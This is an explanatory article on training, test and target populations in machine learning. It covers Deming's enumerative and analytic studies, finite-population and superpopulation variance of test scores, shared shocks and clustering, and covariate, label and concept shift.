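# Training, Test and Target Populations in Machine Learning

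## What are the training, test and target populations?

A population is the set of cases, or the source of cases, about which someone wants to draw a conclusion. In supervised machine learning, developers fit a model to examples with known outcomes, and the model is then used to predict unknown outcomes. A statistical office may predict the turnover of businesses it did not survey, and a hospital may predict which of its patients will need a second operation. The training population is the source of the examples used to fit the model. The test population is the source of the examples held back to measure the model's error. The target population is the set of cases for which someone wants predictions. Textbooks usually treat the training and test populations as probability distributions, which can supply unlimited examples, whereas the target population is in most uses a finite list of actual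 firms, patients or images. Statisticians worked out the difference between these two kinds of population before machine learning existed as a field, using the example of a machine that makes bolts.

### The box and the machine

W. Edwards Deming, a statistician at the US Bureau of the Census, used the example of a bolt-making machine in 1942. *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (Puts, Salgado and Daas, 2024) builds its account of machine learning on the same example. The industrialist who owns the machine packs its bolts into boxes of 100 for retailers. Some bolts are defective, meaning they miss the specification for size, weight or heat resistance. The owner can ask how many bolts in a given box are defective, or how many defective bolts the machine makes on average.

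Anyone with a gauge can answer the question about the box by measuring every bolt. The answer is a fixed whole number from 0 to 100. Chance enters only if the owner tests a sample of, say, twenty bolts, and then the only random thing is which twenty. No box can settle the question about the machine. Suppose the machine spoils one bolt in twenty over the long run. A box of 100 will then hold exactly five defective bolts less than one time in five, so an owner who finds eight has learnt a fact about that box but has only some evidence about the machine. The question about the machine also covers bolts that do not exist yet.

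A finite population is a set $U = \{1, 2, \dots, N\}$ of identifiable units, where a unit is one case, such as a bolt, a business, a patient or an image. Each unit $i$ has fixed features $x_i$, which a model takes as input, and a fixed outcome $y_i$, which the model is meant to predict. The definition doesn't involve probability, so the mean and variance of the outcomes in $U$ are calculated directly from the $N$ values.

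A population can also be a generating distribution $P$, a probability distribution over pairs $(X, Y)$ of features and outcomes from which data are drawn at random. Survey statisticians call it an infinite population or a superpopulation. It is infinite in the sense that the process that generates the data can always produce another draw. A random sample from $P$ consists of independent draws that all follow $P$. The idea of a unit is less natural here, as Puts and colleagues point out, because the mathematical definition of a random variable does not include units; a unit can only mean one run of the process, such as making one bolt.

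These two conceptions of a population correspond to two kinds of inference. Design-based inference treats the values in $U$ as fixed, so the only randomness comes from how the sample is drawn. It requires a probability sample, drawn by a random procedure that gives every unit a known, non-zero chance of selection, called its inclusion probability, $\pi_i$. If twenty bolts are drawn at random from a box of 100, every bolt has $\pi_i = 0.2$. Model-based inference treats the outcomes as random draws from an assumed model. According to the review *Sample survey theory and methods*, Brewer in 1963 and Royall in 1970 developed this approach for surveys. Hansen, Madow and Tepping showed in 1983 that it can perform poorly in large samples when the assumed model is wrong.

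### Frames and loss

Drawing a sample from a population requires some means of reaching its units. In *Uncertainties in Statistical Data, and Their Relation to the Design and Management*, Deming (1961) called everything that one wishes to study, accessible or not, the universe. He called the list, map or file that gives access to it the frame, a concept he credited to the statistician Frederick Stephan. A frame may not cover the whole universe. Deming mentions a study of typewriter use in businesses, where the frame leaves out small establishments, and he insists that only someone who knows the trade can judge whether the results would still be useful.

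Deming tells of a delegate to the United Nations Statistical Commission who warned against random sampling because a sample of Norwegian farms would miscount the country's pigs, some of which live in towns. Deming thought this confused the frame, the list from which a sample is drawn, with the universe, the whole population of interest. A complete count of the farms would also have missed the town pigs, so the fault lay in the list rather than the sampling. His rule was that statistical theory supports conclusions about the frame, but not about anything outside it. A small standard error is therefore no evidence that the frame covers the universe well. In machine learning, the frame is whatever pool developers can take examples from, such as one hospital's records or the websites a crawler managed to download.

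To say how well a model $f$ predicts, one needs a loss $\ell(f(x), y)$, a number that measures how bad it is to predict $f(x)$ when the outcome turns out to be $y$. For a yes-or-no prediction the loss may be 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise; for a quantity such as turnover it is often the squared difference. The mean loss then comes in two versions:

$$R_U(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in U} \ell(f(x_i), y_i), \qquad R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(X), Y)\big].$$

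$R_U$ is an average over $N$ units that exist, so anyone who learnt all $N$ outcomes could compute it exactly. $R_P$ is an average over everything the process might produce, weighted by probability, and no finite amount of data yields it exactly. A hospital that wants to know how many of this year's patients its model will misjudge needs $R_U$, while a company deciding whether the model is worth selling for the next five years needs something closer to $R_P$. The same distinction applies to other quantities. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), a paper on combining a few measured outcomes with many predicted ones, distinguishes a parameter $\theta_N$ for the finite population from a parameter $\theta_0$ for the superpopulation. Both solve the same equation, with a sum over the $N$ units for $\theta_N$ and an integral over the distribution for $\theta_0$.

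### What a complete count can settle

Deming thought that the difference between the box and the machine should govern how people design studies and what they conclude from them. *On a classification of the problems of statistical inference* (Deming, 1942) calls a problem type A when it concerns a product that already exists, and type B when the product may not exist yet and the evidence has to come from other output of the same or a similar process. Deming later spoke of enumerative and analytic studies. *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (Deming, 1975) defines an enumerative study as one where someone will act on the units in the frame, and an analytic study as one where someone will act on the process that produced them. Assaying samples from a shipload of ore to decide what to pay for it is enumerative. So is the census that determines how many seats in Congress an area gets, because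 the seats depend on how many people live there and not on why. Trials of wheat varieties, drugs and factory methods are analytic. A wheat trial, for example, is run to help farmers choose what to sow, rather than to learn about the wheat in the trial plots.

He suggested telling the two apart by imagining a study that examines every unit in the frame. This 100 per cent sample gives the complete answer in an enumerative study, apart from any faults in the method of measurement, but is still inconclusive in an analytic study. For example, testing every part that a factory made last week eliminates sampling error but doesn't settle which production method to use next month.

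The same reasoning makes a census into a sample. Deming (1941), in *Some thoughts on statistical inference*, argued that someone who counts everything a factory made last month has merely taken a larger sample of what the same machines might have made. Births, deaths, migrations and careers depend on countless accidents as well as social and economic causes, so even a flawless census describes only one of the many populations that the same causes might have produced. Deming and Stephan (1941), in *On the interpretation of censuses as samples*, noted that a census becomes a sample only when someone wants to generalise from it. As the legally required inventory of the people present on a given date, it has to be complete. Puts and colleagues point out that a census of a village with three centenarians counts them without sampling error, but three people are far too few to estimate a villager's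 chance of living to 100.

Deming stressed two reasons why a complete count can be inadequate for an analytic purpose. In 1941 he wrote mostly about the different results that the same system of causes might produce. These differ only by chance, which probability theory handles very well. By 1975 he was emphasizing processes that change. He argued that the exact conditions of an experiment never recur, and that no statistical method extends a result to other patients, other soils or a longer use of a drug than the trial covered. He quoted an airline's assurance that nine aircraft would have flown 1,250 hours of tests "under all conditions" before entering service, and asked how past tests could cover every future condition.

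Deming's positive example came from a railway that hauled iron ore. Two years of tests had shown little relation between the number of loaded cars in a train and the average weight of ore per car. That finding was useful for planning because the engineers and accountants were confident that the next years would be like the last. Deming remarked that this confidence could not have come from statistical theory.

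Machine learning in official statistics involves both the box, a fixed population, and the machine, the process that produces it. When a statistical office publishes the total turnover of the country's businesses for one quarter, it is describing the box. When it fits a model to estimate that total, it is studying the machine, because the model has to capture a relation between turnover and other features that holds for businesses outside the training data. Puts and colleagues note that survey statisticians were already doing this with linear regression inside design-based estimates, a practice known as model-assisted estimation. Conclusions about the machine and the box rest on different grounds, and a prediction for a real business needs both.

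### From the training distribution to the target population

Puts and colleagues proposed the Total Machine Learning Error model to keep track of what can go wrong along the way. It adapts the total survey error model, an older framework that lists sources of error in surveys. These include a sampling frame that omits people or includes the wrong ones, chance differences in who is sampled, respondents who refuse, and questions that people misunderstand. Saidani and colleagues had objected in 2023 that such categories do not translate easily to machine learning. Puts and colleagues accept this and do not try to quantify each error. Puts (2025) was still presenting the framework in *From technology to methodology* at the World Statistics Congress in October 2025.

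The framework has one line for measurement and one for representation. The measurement line covers mistakes in the recorded features and outcomes, including those of human annotators, so Puts and colleagues object to calling a training set the ground truth. They still assume that true values exist behind the recorded ones. Deming did not assume this, and he judged a sample against a complete count as people had actually carried it out, errors included. Someone who follows Deming would take the fixed values of a finite population to be whatever a full count by the same methods would record.

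The representation line shows how populations, frames and samples lead to one another. Puts and colleagues illustrate it with a model that predicts the turnover of businesses for a periodic statistic. The office knows certain features of every business, such as size and industry. The model is a regression tree, which sorts businesses into groups using a series of yes-or-no questions about their features. It predicts a business's turnover as the average turnover of the training businesses in its group. In the bolt machine example, the machine corresponds to the country's economy and each box to the data for one period.

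| Link in the chain | Kind of object | In the turnover example |
|---|---|---|
| Training distribution, $P_{tr}$ | distribution | the economy that generated the training data |
| Training frame | finite set | businesses from which the office can take training examples |
| Training sample, $s_{tr}$ | finite set | businesses whose turnover the office uses to fit the tree |
| Test sample, $s_{test}$ | finite set | businesses held back to measure the tree's error |
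| Target distribution, $P$ | distribution | the economy in the period of interest |
| Target population, $U$ | finite set | the businesses active in that period |

The training distribution $P_{tr}$ comes first because there is nothing to sample until the process has run. Puts and colleagues define it as the distribution of the outcome given the features, $F(Y \mid X)$. A joint distribution of features and outcome is more convenient for mean loss, which also depends on how often different feature values occur. If a tree predicts turnover well for shops and badly for shipyards, its mean loss rises when shipyards make up a larger share of the population, even if turnover still depends on the features in the same way.

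The process produces a finite pool of units called the training frame. The frame may omit some kinds of business, count others twice or include them in unrepresentative proportions. If it contains hardly any construction firms, the office has little basis for estimating how their turnover depends on their staff, however carefully it samples.

The office then selects the training sample from the frame, ideally as a probability sample. In the turnover example the selection affects the tree itself. If $G$ is one of the tree's groups, the prediction for every business in $G$ is a weighted average over the training businesses that fall into it:

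$$\hat{y}_G = \frac{\sum_{k \in s_{tr} \cap G} y_k/\pi_k}{\sum_{k \in s_{tr} \cap G} 1/\pi_k}.$$

A business that had a one in ten chance of selection counts ten times as much as a business that was certain to be in the sample. Without the weights, the average would lean towards the businesses the office sampled heavily, which in business surveys are usually the large ones. Puts and colleagues warn that a training sample that mirrors its frame is necessary for a good model but not sufficient, because the frame may come from a distribution far from the target's.

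In usual good practice, developers split the available data at random into a training part and a test part, which ensures that both come from $P_{tr}$. The test population in ordinary machine learning is therefore the same as the training population. A good test score supports internal validity, meaning that the relations the model has learnt hold in the population the data came from. Such a test cannot establish external validity, meaning that the predictions hold beyond that population. Puts and colleagues would prefer to test a model on a sample from a different part of the population. An office that trains on earlier periods and tests on the next one already does something similar.

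At the far end of the chain stand the target distribution $P$ and the finite target population $U$. The office applies the tree to every business in $U$ and combines the predictions into an estimate of total turnover:

$$\hat{T} = \sum_{k \in U} \hat{y}_k + \sum_{k \in s} \frac{y_k - \hat{y}_k}{\pi_k}.$$

The left-hand sum adds up the predictions. The right-hand sum adds up the tree's errors for the businesses in $s$ whose turnover the office observed, scaled up to the whole population. Dagdoug and Haziza (2026) review estimators of this kind in *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling*. The correction is possible because the sample $s$ is drawn from $U$ by a known random procedure. For simplicity, Puts and colleagues also assume that the frame is complete, everybody answers and nobody misreports.

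Under such conditions, one does not even need the distributions. *On design-unbiased algorithmic Machine Learning* (2026) starts from a finite population with known features, a random sample with known outcomes and a random split of that sample into training and test sets, so all the randomness comes from draws the statistician makes. Most users of a model have no such sample. They fit it to last year's data, or to another country's, and apply it to cases whose outcomes they have not observed. How well the model predicts those outcomes depends on how $P_{tr}$ relates to $U$.

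### Comparing a distribution with a list

That relation is awkward to state because $P_{tr}$ is a probability distribution and $U$ is a list of businesses. $P_{tr}$ assigns probabilities to all possible combinations of features and turnover, including combinations that no business has ever shown. Two lists are easy to compare by looking at how much the share of businesses below each level of turnover differs between them. Comparing two distributions is also easy, since there are many measures of the distance between them. To compare $P_{tr}$ with $U$, one must first put them in the same form.

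One could turn $U$ into a distribution by giving each of its units the probability $1/N$. This works for a single variable but poorly for the relation between outcome and features, which a model is supposed to capture. With more than a handful of features, most combinations occur in only one business, so the distribution of turnover given those features is a single number. The conversion also fails to separate chance variation from a change in the process that produced the units. A box with eight defective bolts differs from a machine's long-run rate of one in twenty, but the difference alone does not show whether the machine has worn down or the box has more defects by chance.

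Puts and colleagues instead take what survey statisticians call the superpopulation approach. They treat $U$ as one realisation of the target distribution $P$, one of many populations that $P$ could have generated. Since $P_{tr}$ and $P$ are both distributions, the distance between them expresses how well the training population represents the target. For instance, past data represent the present to the extent that turnover still depends on the features in the same way.

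*Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) spells out the construction. A superpopulation produces an endless sequence of independent units that all follow one distribution; the finite population is the first $N$ of them; a sampling design then picks $n$ of those $N$. Randomness thus enters twice, when the process settles which units exist and when the statistician chooses among them. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) splits the error of an estimate accordingly. If $\theta_N$ is the mean of the finite population, $\theta$ the mean of the superpopulation and $\hat\theta_n$ an estimate from $n$ sampled units, then

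$$\hat\theta_n - \theta = (\hat\theta_n - \theta_N) + (\theta_N - \theta).$$

Sampling every unit reduces $\hat\theta_n - \theta_N$ to zero but does not change $\theta_N - \theta$. This is Deming's point about the 100 per cent sample.

The drawback of this device is that only $U$ can be observed. $P$ is an assumption about where $U$ came from, and some statisticians doubt it altogether. Deming suggested approximating the infinite population by several finite ones, far enough apart in time to be independent. Puts and colleagues mention this idea but add that it is not always feasible.

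Machine learning authors often don't specify which of these populations they mean. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022), a survey of the term, reports that "representative sample" is widely used, often without saying what the sample should represent or in what respect. Puts and colleagues hold that a training set should represent the infinite population, not the finite one, though most readers would understand the phrase very differently. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026), a study of 484 life outcomes, is unusually explicit. It limits its claims about people to the families in its survey, without weighting them to match the wider population the survey sampled. It treats the 484 outcomes as the whole population of outcomes because they are not a statistical sample of any larger one.

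### The two gaps

With $P$ in place between the training distribution and the target population, the difference between a model's error on the target units and its error under the training distribution falls into two parts:

$$R_U(f) - R_{P_{tr}}(f) = \big[R_P(f) - R_{P_{tr}}(f)\big] + \big[R_U(f) - R_P(f)\big].$$

The quantity $R_{P_{tr}}(f)$ is what an ordinary test sample estimates, and $R_U(f)$ is what matters to the people who rely on the predictions.

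The gap between $P_{tr}$ and $P$ is a difference between the processes that generate the data. They may differ in the mix of inputs (covariate shift), the frequencies of the outcomes (label shift), or the relation of outcome to inputs (concept shift). A tree fitted before a recession and applied during it is likely to suffer from all three. *Predictive Representativity* (2025) argues, in a study of skin cancer detection, that careful sampling of the training data does not protect against this, because a sample can represent its own population perfectly and still give no information about how a model will perform in a different one.

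The gap between $P$ and $U$ arises by chance. Even when the economy is the same one that generated the training data, this quarter's businesses are one particular set, in which a large exporter may happen to have lost its main customer. If the developers fitted the model without using $U$, this gap averages to zero over all the populations that $P$ might have produced, and it tends to shrink as $N$ grows. The gap between $P_{tr}$ and $P$, however, can be just as large for a million businesses as for a hundred. In any one quarter the two gaps may have opposite signs and cancel, so a tree that predicted well for one set of businesses may have done so by luck.

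## How far can a finite population stray from the distribution that produced it?

Suppose the same process generates both the training data and the target population, so that $P_{tr} = P$, and the developers fitted the model without using any unit of $U$. Then the only remaining gap is the difference between $P$ and $U$ due to chance.

If the bolt machine spoils 2 per cent of its bolts over the long run, and defects occur independently, a box of 100 has no defective bolts with probability $0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$. About one box in twenty has five or more. The defect rate varies less in larger lots. A crate of 10,000 bolts has 200 defects on average, and about nineteen crates in twenty have between 170 and 230, or 1.7 to 2.3 per cent.

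A model's mistakes behave in the same way. Write $L_i = \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$ for the loss on unit $i$. If the units are independent draws from $P$, each $L_i$ has mean $R_P$ and some variance $\sigma^2$, and the average over the $N$ units of $U$ has mean $R_P$ and variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(R_U) = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}.$$

When the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, $\sigma^2 = R_P(1 - R_P)$. The result doesn't require the quantity to be a loss. *Bridging Finite and Super Population Causal Inference* (2017) uses the same step for the average effect of a treatment.

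### One test score, three targets

Let $\hat R$ be a model's average loss over a test sample of $n$ units. People use $\hat R$ to estimate the model's average loss under the process that generated the data, in a separate group of cases, or in the population the test units came from. Its standard error (its typical distance from the quantity being estimated) depends on which of these it estimates.

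If the aim is to estimate the long-run error $R_P$, the test units are $n$ independent draws and their average error has variance $\sigma^2/n$.

If the aim is to predict the error on a target population that shares no units with the test sample, the distance splits into two parts:

$$\hat R - R_U = (\hat R - R_P) - (R_U - R_P).$$

The test sample determines one part and the target population the other. Since they have no units in common, the parts are independent and their variances add up to

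$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{N}\right).$$

The calculation changes if the developers draw the test sample at random from $U$ itself, without replacement. The inference is then design-based, so only the choice of units is random. Let $I_i$ equal 1 if unit $i$ enters the sample and 0 otherwise, and let $d_i = L_i - R_U$, so that $\hat R - R_U = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in U} I_i d_i$. Each $I_i$ has variance $\frac{n}{N}(1 - \frac{n}{N})$. Any two of them have a covariance equal to minus that amount divided by $N - 1$, because choosing one unit leaves fewer places for the rest. The $d_i$ sum to zero, so the products $d_i d_j$ over all pairs of different units sum to $-\sum d_i^2$. Putting these together gives

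$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R - R_U) = \frac{1}{n^2}\cdot\frac{n}{N}\left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)\left(1 + \frac{1}{N-1}\right)\sum_{i \in U} d_i^2 = S^2\left(\frac{1}{n} - \frac{1}{N}\right),$$

where $S^2 = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i \in U} d_i^2$ is the variance of the losses within $U$. Survey statisticians call the factor $1 - n/N$, by which this differs from $S^2/n$, the finite-population correction. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), a paper on shrinking benchmarks for language models, applies an equivalent factor to a random subset of a benchmark's items, and the error vanishes when the subset includes every item.

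The sign in front of $1/N$ changes because the test units now belong to the target. We already know their losses, so we only need to estimate those of the other $N - n$ units.

The table gives results for a model that errs on 10 per cent of cases, so $\sigma = 0.3$, with a test sample of 1,000. The ranges extend 1.96 standard errors either side of 10 per cent.

| What the test score describes | Variance | Standard error (percentage points) | Approximate 95% range |
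|---|---|---|---|
| The process, $R_P$ | $\sigma^2/n$ | 0.95 | 8.1 to 11.9% |
| A separate population of 100 | $\sigma^2(1/n + 1/N)$ | 3.1 | 3.8 to 16.2% |
| A population of 2,000 that contains the test sample | $S^2(1/n - 1/N)$ | 0.67 | 8.7 to 11.3% |

A company that advertises its model's long-run accuracy should report the standard error of 0.95 points. It can halve that figure by testing on four times as many cases.

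A clinic that is about to use the model on its next 100 patients should expect between 4 and 16 mistakes. Its error rate will fall outside the company's range of 8.1 to 11.9 per cent more than half the time, even though that range is correct for the process. More testing would hardly help, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from which 100 patients turn up. Even with a million test cases, the standard error would still be 3.0 percentage points.

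An office that checks a random 1,000 of its 2,000 records can estimate the error on all 2,000 to within about 1.3 points, and checking the rest would remove the uncertainty. That narrow range does not apply to next year's records. To make a claim about the process that produced the records, the office has to add back the variance of $R_U$ around $R_P$, which is $\sigma^2/N$, and this brings the total back to $\sigma^2/n$. *Pro-Active Inference* includes this step in its confidence intervals for the superpopulation mean by adding $n/N$ times the variance of a single outcome. Its experiments check the intervals only against finite-population means, because those are known for its datasets and the superpopulation means generally are not.

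The correction is small when the sample is a small part of the population. Sampling 1 per cent of the population reduces the standard error by half a per cent, while sampling half reduces it by 29 per cent. *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) treats the superpopulation view as an approximation to the finite-population one, valid when the sample is a vanishingly small fraction of the population. The approximation fails for small pools. According to *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), the correction matters for language-model benchmarks whose questions come from tens of sources rather than thousands.

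### When all units share a shock

The variance $\sigma^2/N$ shrinks as the population grows because independent accidents cancel out. Some accidents affect everyone at once. A recession weakens most borrowers in the same year, and a new scanner alters every image that a clinic takes. A simple model adds a shared term to each loss:

$$L_i = R_P + A + e_i,$$

where $A$ is a shock with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$ that takes one value for the whole of $U$, and the $e_i$ are independent with variance $\sigma^2$. Averaging over the $N$ units reduces the $e_i$ but leaves $A$ as it was, so

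$$\mathrm{Var}(R_U) = \tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}.$$

Suppose that a model's error rate averages 10 per cent over many quarters and that shared shocks move it by a standard deviation of 2 points from one quarter to the next. For a population of 100, the standard deviation of the population's error rate $R_U$ is 3.6 points, against 3.0 without shocks. For a population of a million, it is 2.0 points, against 0.03. Above about 225 units, the shocks contribute more to the variance of $R_U$ than independent variation in the units' losses does. Yet the shocks create a correlation of only 0.0044 between the losses of any two units, which an analyst could easily overlook.

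Banking regulators base capital requirements on this effect. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) describes a portfolio of many small loans, in which the risks peculiar to each borrower tend to cancel out and only the risks common to many borrowers matter. The committee, which sets international standards for banks, represents all the common risks by a single factor. Its formula converts a borrower's average probability of default, $PD$, into the probability in a year so bad that only one in a thousand should be worse:

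$$PD_{\text{bad}} = \Phi\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(PD) + \sqrt{R}\,\Phi^{-1}(0.999)}{\sqrt{1 - R}}\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $R$ is the correlation between the values of different borrowers' assets. With an average default rate of 1 per cent and a correlation of 0.15, about 11 per cent of borrowers default in the bad year, however many loans the bank holds. If defaults among 100,000 borrowers were independent, the figure would be 1.1 per cent.

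Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography system on images from five British screening services. It flagged 6.3 per cent of 77,840 women scanned on an older Hologic machine and 10.9 per cent of 4,692 women scanned on a newer one. Independent sampling of 4,692 women would typically move the rate by about 0.35 points, but the gap was 4.6 points. The team later ran the system live in 2023 with a threshold based on images from 2016. It flagged 11.3 per cent of women at one service and 12.3 per cent at another, both above target, and the team adjusted the threshold after about two weeks.

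*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) applied one threshold of a commercial system to 22,673 mammograms from Switzerland. The system flagged 23.5 per cent of those from Siemens machines and 5.0 per cent of those from Philips machines, where it also missed about a third of the cancers. The women's ages, breast density and family history did not explain the difference in scores. Each site used one type of machine at a time, so all the women screened there in a given period shared its effect. Screening more women at a Philips site would measure the error on Philips machines more precisely, but would not bring that error closer to the average over all machines.

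Shared shocks also change what a test sample can establish. If the developers draw the sample from $U$ itself, the shock affects test units and untested units alike, and the variance $S^2(1/n - 1/N)$ still holds. If they test on an earlier quarter, that quarter had a shock of its own. Two independent shocks then separate the test score from the target, and the variance becomes

$$2\tau^2 + \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{N}\right).$$

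With 1,000 test cases, a target population of 100,000 and $\tau$ equal to 2 points, the standard error is 3.0 points, compared with 0.95 points under the formula without shocks.

Whether a recession is an unlucky draw from $P$ or a change in $P$ depends partly on what $P$ covers. If $P$ describes all quarters, good and bad, a recession is one of its possible outcomes. If $P$ describes only ordinary quarters, a recession is a change to a different distribution. *Calibrated inference* (2022) takes the first approach, assuming that batch effects, sampling bias and similar disturbances shift the data's distribution at random. It calculates a single uncertainty from this random shift and the ordinary sampling error. The two are about equally large in its starting case, but the shift would dominate in a very large population with a fixed $\tau$.

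### Two standard errors for one sample

Shocks often affect groups within a population, such as the patients of one hospital or the residents of one region. Statisticians call these groups clusters. Differences between clusters may add to the uncertainty, depending on whether the conclusion is about the clusters in the population or the process that produced them.

Suppose a survey tests a model on 500 people in each of a country's 20 equal regions, and the error rate varies between regions with a standard deviation of 5 points. The standard error for the country's own error rate is about 0.3 points. Even if the survey reached only one person in a thousand, so that the finite population correction for people is negligible, it covered every region, and differences between regions therefore add no sampling error. The standard error for the error rate under the distribution that produced the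 regions is about 1.2 points, because the regions are only 20 draws from that distribution.

Graubard and Korn (2002), in *Inference for Superpopulation Parameters Using Sample Surveys*, found that standard variance formulas for cluster samples can greatly understate uncertainty about the superpopulation, even when the survey includes only a small fraction of the individuals. They illustrated the problem with American health surveys.

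Korn and Graubard (1998), in *Variance Estimation for Superpopulation Parameters*, showed that leaving out the finite-population correction fixes this for simple random samples and for simple random sampling of clusters followed by simple random sampling within them. It does not work for stratified samples, in which the survey draws separately from each of several groups, or for samples that favour large units. If a stratified survey samples each group in proportion to its size, leaving out the correction adds the variance within groups, divided by $N$. But the variance of the finite population's mean around the distribution's mean is the total variance divided by $N$, and the total includes the differences between groups.

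Economists face the same choice when they have complete data. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis*, consider a researcher who has data on all 50 American states and compares the average outcome in two sets of them. The difference is known with certainty, so its standard error should be zero. Researchers usually report a positive one, which implicitly treats the 50 states as a sample from a superpopulation. The economists think researchers should first decide what they want to know. They also point out that uncertainty can remain with complete data when the question is causal. A researcher studying how a higher minimum wage affects earnings sees each state either with it or without it, but never both.

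*When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) includes a simulation of 10 million units in 100 equal clusters. A treatment raises the outcome by 1 in half of the clusters and lowers it by 1 in the other half, so its average effect is zero. The simulation repeatedly samples 1 per cent of all units at random. The ordinary robust standard error, which ignores clusters, averaged 0.007, and its 95 per cent intervals contained the true effect 95.0 per cent of the time. The clustered standard error averaged 0.051, and its intervals contained the true effect every time.

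The clustered standard error is too large for this population, but it and the robust standard error are both correct "for different estimands", meaning different quantities to estimate. The clustered standard error assumes that the population has many more clusters than the 100 in the sample. If the 100 had been randomly selected from 1,000, the clustered standard error would have been right and the robust one far too small. Researchers can't tell from the sample whether other clusters exist, so they have to know how the data were collected. The 2022 revision of *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* provides estimators for intermediate cases, in which the clustered standard error is too large and the robust one too small.

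The same reasoning applies to a model tested on patients from 100 hospitals. The manager of those hospitals can ignore the differences between them if the test patients are a random sample of all the hospitals' patients, but someone who plans to sell the model to other hospitals has to take those differences into account.

### Where the gap can be ignored

If units are independent and outcomes aren't rare, the gap between $P$ and $U$ soon becomes unimportant as $U$ grows. Once a separate target population has ten times as many units as the test sample, allowing for the gap increases the standard error by less than 5 per cent. An office that tests a model on 1,000 businesses and applies it to 100,000 could safely use $\sigma^2/n$ as the variance if businesses failed or prospered independently.

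Small areas are different because a national statistical office may have millions of records but need figures for a district with 80 firms. *Sample survey theory and methods* attributes the growth of small-area estimation to the demand for such figures in policy and the allocation of funds, and to the large standard errors of estimates based on each area's own sample. The US Census Bureau was using models for this purpose as early as 1947. Many later models include a random effect for each area, which corresponds to $A$ and represents whatever makes that area differ from what its recorded features would predict.

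Even in a large population, the observed rate of a rare event can vary substantially by chance. American mortality statistics are complete counts, yet in *Implementation of New Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts for Mortality*, Kochanek, Murphy and colleagues treat the number of deaths as one of many results that could have arisen under the same circumstances. If deaths follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of infrequent events, the relative standard error of a count of $D$ deaths is $1/\sqrt{D}$. A cancer death rate of 186.0 per 100,000, based on 565,469 deaths, has a 95 per cent interval of 185.5 to 186.5. A rate of 39.5 per 100,000 among American Indian and Alaska Native girls aged one to four, based on 50 deaths, has an interval of 29.3 to 52.1. For data up to 2022, the National Center for Health Statistics withheld rates based on fewer than 20 deaths.

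Estimating a rate from a sample is also harder when events are rare. One dataset in *Pro-Active Inference* contains 142,404 card transactions, of which 223 are fraudulent. A random 2.5 per cent sample would include about 5.6 frauds on average, too few for the usual normal approximation to be reliable. Under uniform sampling, 95 per cent confidence intervals covered the true fraud rate 92.1 per cent of the time. The paper's own method, which used a model's uncertainty to choose transactions, covered it only 64.6 per cent of the time. The model had given 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1 per cent of being fraudulent, so the sampling could easily miss them, and a sample without them produced an estimate that was too low and an interval that was too narrow.

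Single periods are the hardest case, because adding more units does not help. The Poisson interval for a year's deaths assumes that people die independently, so it does not account for epidemics. A test sample from one quarter contains a single value of $A$, however many cases it includes, and gives no information about $\tau$. Estimating $\tau$ takes several periods. Even with five quarters and perfectly measured error rates, the estimate has a standard error of about a third of $\tau$ if the shocks follow a normal distribution.

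## How do the training distribution and the target population come to differ, and what does that do to predictions?

The calculations so far assumed that one process produced both the training data and the target population. Usually the processes differ, and the model's mean loss under $P$ then differs from its mean loss under $P_{tr}$. A larger test sample from $P_{tr}$ does not reveal this gap. The size of the gap depends on which part of the distribution has changed and how the model uses that part.

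### Two ways to factor a distribution

One can write the joint distribution of features and outcome in two ways:

$$P(X, Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X) = P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y).$$

Covariate shift is a change in $P(X)$ while $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. Label shift is a change in $P(Y)$ while $P(X \mid Y)$ stays the same. Concept shift is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, the relationship between the features and the outcome.

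Amos Storkey, in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009), ties the choice between the two forms to cause and effect. Smoking habits affect a person's risk of lung cancer five years later, but future cancer cannot affect present habits. A public smoking ban therefore changes $P(X)$, the distribution of habits, but not the risk that goes with a given habit. With email the direction is reversed, since a message contains certain words because it is spam. If spam becomes more common, $P(Y)$ changes, but each spam message looks much the same.

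The categories overlap because, by Bayes' rule, a change in $P(Y)$ also changes $P(Y \mid X)$ when $P(X \mid Y)$ stays fixed. If a word appears in 10 per cent of spam and 1 per cent of other mail, a message containing it is spam with probability 0.71 when a fifth of all mail is spam, and 0.94 when three fifths is. A filter that learnt 0.71 under the first condition gives too low a probability under the second. Storkey warns that a model of $P(Y \mid X)$ can work very well in stable conditions and still fail after this kind of shift.

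### Where the differences come from

Any part of the distribution can change over time. Puts and colleagues describe a model that identified innovative companies from the text of their websites. Its accuracy was 93 per cent at first but fell fairly quickly when the statisticians applied the model to later copies of the same websites. The companies were the same, so the likely cause is that either the text or its relationship to innovation had changed.

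The cost of an outdated relation is easiest to see with squared loss. Let $m_{tr}(x)$ be the average outcome of units with features $x$ under the training distribution, and $m(x)$ the same average under the target distribution. A model that has learnt $m_{tr}$ perfectly has mean loss

$$R_P(m_{tr}) = \mathbb{E}_P\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y \mid X)\big] + \mathbb{E}_P\big[(m_{tr}(X) - m(X))^2\big].$$

The expected variance is the loss that even the best possible model would have. The squared difference is the extra loss from using the old relation. More training data from $P_{tr}$ bring a fitted model closer to $m_{tr}$, so they do not reduce this extra loss.

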